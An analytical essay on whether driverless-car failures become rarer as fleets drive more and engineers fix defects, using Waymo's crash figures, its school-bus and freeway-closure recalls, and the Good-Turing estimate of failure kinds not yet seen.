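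Small error rates matter more when a model works through a task in many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. If a single error spoils the result, the chance of success is

*0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent*

As with compounding errors in imitation learning, the bad result comes from the length of the task. But the calculation assumes that errors go uncorrected. Lawsen made the same point about similar calculations for long puzzle solutions.

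Suppose instead that a checker examines each step and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The model repeats a rejected step until it passes, and the checker never rejects a correct step. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right on one try, the chance that the accepted step is right is

*p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]*

If *p* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.9, this is 0.95 ÷ 0.955, or about 99.5 percent. The chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36 to 90 percent.

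The improvement depends on the checker catching the errors that the model makes. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may misread the problem in the same way. If it misses half of the errors for this reason and catches 90 percent of the rest, it catches only 45 percent overall, and the chance of completing the 20 steps correctly drops to about 57 percent.

Perfectly checking the finished result can help even more than checking each step. If each full attempt succeeds 36 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 99 percent. This helps explain how a model that still makes mistakes on simple questions can contribute to a very difficult proof, since a computer can reject every faulty attempt. A triage chatbot has no such check, because nobody can be certain at the time whether a patient's asthma attack will get worse.

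## Whether rare failures run out as data and fixes accumulate

The operator of a driverless fleet usually learns within days that a car has made a mistake. Engineers can then correct the software in every car. If each correction removed a weakness for good, failures would become rarer as the fleet drove further. How much rarer depends on how many kinds of failure there are and whether the corrections work without causing new problems. Waymo's record is a useful test because the company must report safety defects to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

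### The case from scale and data

A fleet meets rare situations far more often than any one driver does. If a hazard arises once in 10 million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 800 years. Waymo's cars were covering 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that rate, the fleet would meet the hazard about every five weeks, and engineers can then apply what they learn from one car to all of them.

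Training on more data can also improve a model in situations that no engineer has singled out. In many learned models, the average error falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, *n*:

*error ≈ c × n⁻ᵃ*

If *a* is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the error, and 100 times as much cuts it to a quarter. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that their models for predicting traffic and planning a path follow a similar law as training computation increases. But the law describes average error, which depends mostly on common situations. If common situations make up 99.9 percent of the examples, the average error can halve with no improvement in the remaining 0.1 percent.

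Developers also argue that regulators should care about total harm, and that a car can reduce it even when it fails to avoid a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quoted Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. The comparison is the company's own and takes the car's initial speed as given. NHTSA opened an investigation that includes how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time.

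### Waymo's crash record

NPR reported that in December 2025 Waymo said its cars' rate of crashes with serious injuries was 91 percent lower than human drivers' in the same cities, and their rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92 percent lower. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury.

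This kind of comparison starts with the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes and the driverless fleet had 2, a reduction of 95 percent. Chance could easily have made the fleet's count higher or lower, and the usual 95 percent interval for the underlying average runs from about 0.2 to 7.2 crashes. The true reduction would then lie between 82 and 99 percent. Even 82 percent would be a very large improvement, so random variation is unlikely to account for a gap as wide as the one Waymo reports.

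The choice of human benchmark matters more. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, while driverless companies must report theirs, so an analyst has to adjust the human figures upwards. The human miles should also come from similar streets at similar hours. NPR noted that two independent analyses, by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

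The record contains much less evidence about deaths. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and at 2 million miles a week it would have reached about 240 million by November 2026. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.6 deaths over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 7 percent chance of driving that far without a death.

Freeways are also a small part of Waymo's record. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has since suspended them twice, so an average over all its miles mostly reflects driving on ordinary streets.

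### The long tail of rare situations

The opposing view, associated with the driverless-car safety specialist Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, is that the situations that cause failures are so varied that fixing any one of them removes little of the total risk. Statisticians call such a collection of individually rare cases a long tail, or a heavy tail if together they account for much of the total.

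Suppose two fleets each fail once in 100,000 miles. The first has ten kinds of failure, each occurring once in a million miles. The second has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. After 100 million miles, each fleet has had about 1,000 failures. The first fleet's engineers have seen every kind about 100 times, and if they fix all ten, the failures stop. The second fleet's engineers have seen only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds, and fixing all of these would lower the failure rate by less than 10 percent.

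Real failures probably fall between these extremes. Suppose five groups of failures each account for a fifth of all failures. Each kind of failure in the first group occurs once in a million miles, each kind in the second once in 10 million, and so on up to once in 10 billion. Engineers then remove roughly another fifth of failures each time the fleet's total mileage grows tenfold. At 2 million miles a week, a fleet would take almost a century to drive 10 billion miles.

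The calculation treats each kind of failure as separate, but developers can object that a learned model doesn't work that way. Training on one flooded road may help on another, much as GraphCast could use heavy rain elsewhere to forecast the rain in Dubai. But small differences can prevent this. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* (2026) reports that Koopman told The Verge that Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to driving software that learns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. A familiar object in an unfamiliar setting can mislead such software. If Koopman is right, the model may treat what a person would call one situation, such as "closed lanes", as hundreds of different ones.

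### The Good-Turing estimate

Engineers can estimate how much of the tail they have yet to see. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953:

*chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of failures recorded*

If a company has recorded 1,000 failures and 120 of them are each the only example of their kind, the next failure has about a 12 percent chance of being of a new kind.

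The reason is that the last of the 1,000 records is a new kind of failure only if none of the other 999 is of the same kind, and 120 of the records are the only one of their kind. If the failures arose independently under constant conditions, each record was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was new is 120 in 1,000. The chance that the next failure will be new is almost the same.

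The 12 percent also estimates the share of the failure rate that comes from kinds of failure nobody has recorded. Perfectly fixing every kind in the log would therefore lower the rate by about 88 percent. In the example with 10,000 rare kinds, about 905 of the 1,000 failures would be the only one of their kind, so the formula gives 90 percent. That matches the share of the failure rate that would remain after the company had fixed every kind it had seen.

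The estimate has practical weaknesses. It depends on how finely engineers divide failures into kinds, since every failure is unique if they record enough detail. It assumes that failures are independent, but several cars can make the same mistake at the same roadworks. It also assumes that the roads and the software stay the same, while a growing company keeps changing both. Finally, it doesn't account for how much harm each failure could do.

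### The school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained in its December 2025 filing with NHTSA that it had designed the cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, its software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

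This feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes wrongly judged that the car was blocking a bus. The failure therefore came from an update to one part of the software interacting with an older rule in another. A count of fixes leaves out the new kinds of failure that each release can add.

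Waymo found the cause quickly. The first event it later attributed to the defect happened on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the defect.

The correction did not end the violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November, cited the Austin school district's count of 19 incidents. By late January the district had documented 23, and its spokesperson told Blad that the incidents had continued after the recall. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January and another on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

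One possible explanation is that the passing had more than one cause. Waymo's engineers found the defect while studying "increased rates" of passing, which implies that some cars had been passing buses before. Fixing the new defect would have left the older causes in place. The November release also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, according to the same filing, so Waymo evidently knew there was more to correct.

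In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quoted the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

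NHTSA's statement shows that the remedy was incomplete, but the remedy may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The defective software was in wide use for about two months before the correction, while nearly twelve months passed between the correction and the query. If, for example, 20 incidents had occurred in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the remedy, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a period without citations can include violations that no camera or police officer recorded, as well as summer months when schools are closed.

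### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars continued to enter freeway construction zones after more than one remedy. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how well the cars recognized closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction. This brought the total to 13, and Waymo stopped freeway driving again.

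The filing gives two reasons for the behaviour. The software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or it did not recognise the construction zone. Correcting the weighting could stop a car from swerving into roadworks it recognises, but it would not fix the perception problem in a car that does not recognise them. The filing joins the two reasons with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the 13 incursions each one explains.

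Waymo's remedy addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the car slow down if it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more. It began installing the software on 16 June, the day before the original date on its recall notice to NHTSA, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 29 July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return.

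The incursions resumed in the autumn, with at least eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to the new recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November Waymo made another change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The incidents involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth, so the newer equipment had evidently not removed the weakness.

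On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and one that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates effective fixes. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reported that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company continued to serve ordinary streets.

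Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo said that this problem had caused no collisions or injuries, and it was still working on a remedy. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

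The freeway record is the strongest evidence here for the long-tail view. Engineers knew about the hazard, had 13 examples and designed a remedy, but cars entered closed lanes again within about four months. The counts do not show whether the remedy reduced the rate per mile. There were 13 incursions in just over five weeks in the spring and 11 in just under six weeks in the autumn, but Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin in the meantime. If its freeway mileage doubled, the rate per mile fell by more than half.

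### Waymo's recalls as a test

Waymo's earlier recalls offer some support for the developers. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) described a recall that followed 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo made a series of software improvements, and the version it finished installing in December 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. That is Waymo's own assessment, but none of its later recalls described here involves gates or chains.

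These are the recalls in order, with the incidents that prompted them:

| Recall | Kind of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wrong prediction of a towed vehicle's movement | 2 collisions |
| 2024 | Collision with a utility pole | 1 collision |
| May 2025 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions |
| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus is stopped | 12 citations |
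| May 2026 | Driving into flood water | 1 event |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 13 incursions |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 incursions |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for an officer's signals | 1 collision |

If the two freeway recalls are of the same kind, each of the other six of the eight recalls is the only one of its kind. The Good-Turing estimate would then give a 75 percent chance that the next recall concerns something new. Counting incidents instead of recalls gives 57 failures, of which three (the pole, the flood and the officer) are each the only example of their kind, and the estimate drops to about 5 percent.

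Neither figure is reliable. A successful fix prevents repeats, so a list of recalls contains more failures seen only once than an unrepaired system would produce. Incident counts are biased the other way, because Waymo and the regulator tend to act after the same failure has happened several times. The seven cars on 18 May were also probably not seven independent failures. A proper estimate would need a log of all failures, including those too minor for a recall.

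The number of recalls is no better as a measure of progress. Waymo had two in 2025 and four in 2026, but it was also driving more. It provided 250,000 paid rides a week in May 2025, according to KTVU, and over half a million trips a week by November 2026. Recalls per trip were therefore roughly constant, with too few recalls to establish a trend. Waymo also entered new cities and road types, which would expose more weaknesses even if its software were improving everywhere it already drove.

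Fixes can greatly reduce a specific failure, as Waymo reported for gates and chains, but weaknesses can persist after engineers have examples of them. A fix may address only one of several causes or cover only some versions of a situation, and an update can introduce a new failure.

### A low average and a recurring weakness

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with its repeated freeway incursions because the incursions hardly affect that rate. All 24 ended without a collision, so none counts as a crash. Even a dangerous pattern of incursions would change the rate very little. Suppose again that human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes and the fleet had 2, and that each incursion had a 2 percent chance of causing another. The 24 incursions would add about half a crash to the expected total, and the fleet would still have about 94 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

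The lack of collisions is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. By the 3/*n* rule, 24 incursions without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12 percent per incursion, and the true limit is higher because several cars sometimes entered the same closure. The outcome also depends on where workers are standing.

The people at risk may not be the people who benefit. A fleet with fewer crashes overall protects its passengers and most other road users, while construction workers bear the risk from cars that enter closed lanes. A regulator who looks only at total harm would treat a crash avoided at a junction as making up for one caused in a work zone. Worker-safety rules generally don't let an employer make that trade, and a regulator need not allow it either if the weakness can be dealt with separately.

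If the human benchmark is fair, a regulator can conclude from a low average crash rate that the service as a whole probably prevents injuries, which is a good reason not to shut it down. The average crash rate does not justify a conclusion about freeways, which contributed few of the miles, or about any rare situation on them. A recurring weakness justifies a restriction where the weakness matters, but it is not evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers in general. California's order is consistent with both conclusions, since it closed the freeways to Waymo and left ordinary streets open.

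Developers can fairly object that such a restriction could increase total harm, even while it protects construction workers, if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on open freeways. Some passengers will travel by freeway with a human driver instead, and others will take longer routes on streets with more junctions and pedestrians. The objection would be weaker if Waymo could reliably keep its cars off freeways with roadworks while using the rest. It tried a version of this on 6 November, but three of its cars entered closed lanes three days later.

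### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figures are how many stopped school buses and closed lanes Waymo's cars encountered with each version of the software. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, as Blad reported. Suppose there are 2,000 a week and the cars had illegally passed one bus in 5,000 before a fix. After 15,000 encounters without a violation, which would take less than eight school weeks, a regulator could be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen. NHTSA could then have judged the remedy by early 2026, if Waymo had reported every encounter and someone had checked the recordings.

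Freeway closures would take longer to test because cars meet fewer of them, and several cars at the same closure should count as one trial. Waymo could speed this up by sending cars with trained drivers through many different closures, which California's order still allows, and reporting each time a driver had to intervene.

To test the larger claim, Waymo would need to publish all its failures, sorted by a scheme outsiders had agreed to in advance, along with the miles driven in each city and on each type of road. Analysts could then calculate the Good-Turing estimate for successive periods in places where Waymo already operated. If the developers are right, both the failure rate and the proportion of failures that are of new kinds should fall steadily. If the tail is as heavy as Koopman's argument implies, most failures will soon be of new kinds and the total rate will decline very slowly.

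Analysts would also have to record whether each fixed failure returned, in what form and after which update. A hold-out test could show whether the software learns about a whole class of situations or only the examples it has seen. For instance, engineers could train one version without any closures marked by widely spaced cones, then test it on them. If it did nearly as well as a version trained with them, a moderate number of examples might cover most closures. If it drove through the gaps, Waymo would need examples of each new arrangement of cones, or a guard that keeps the car out of any lane that might be closed.
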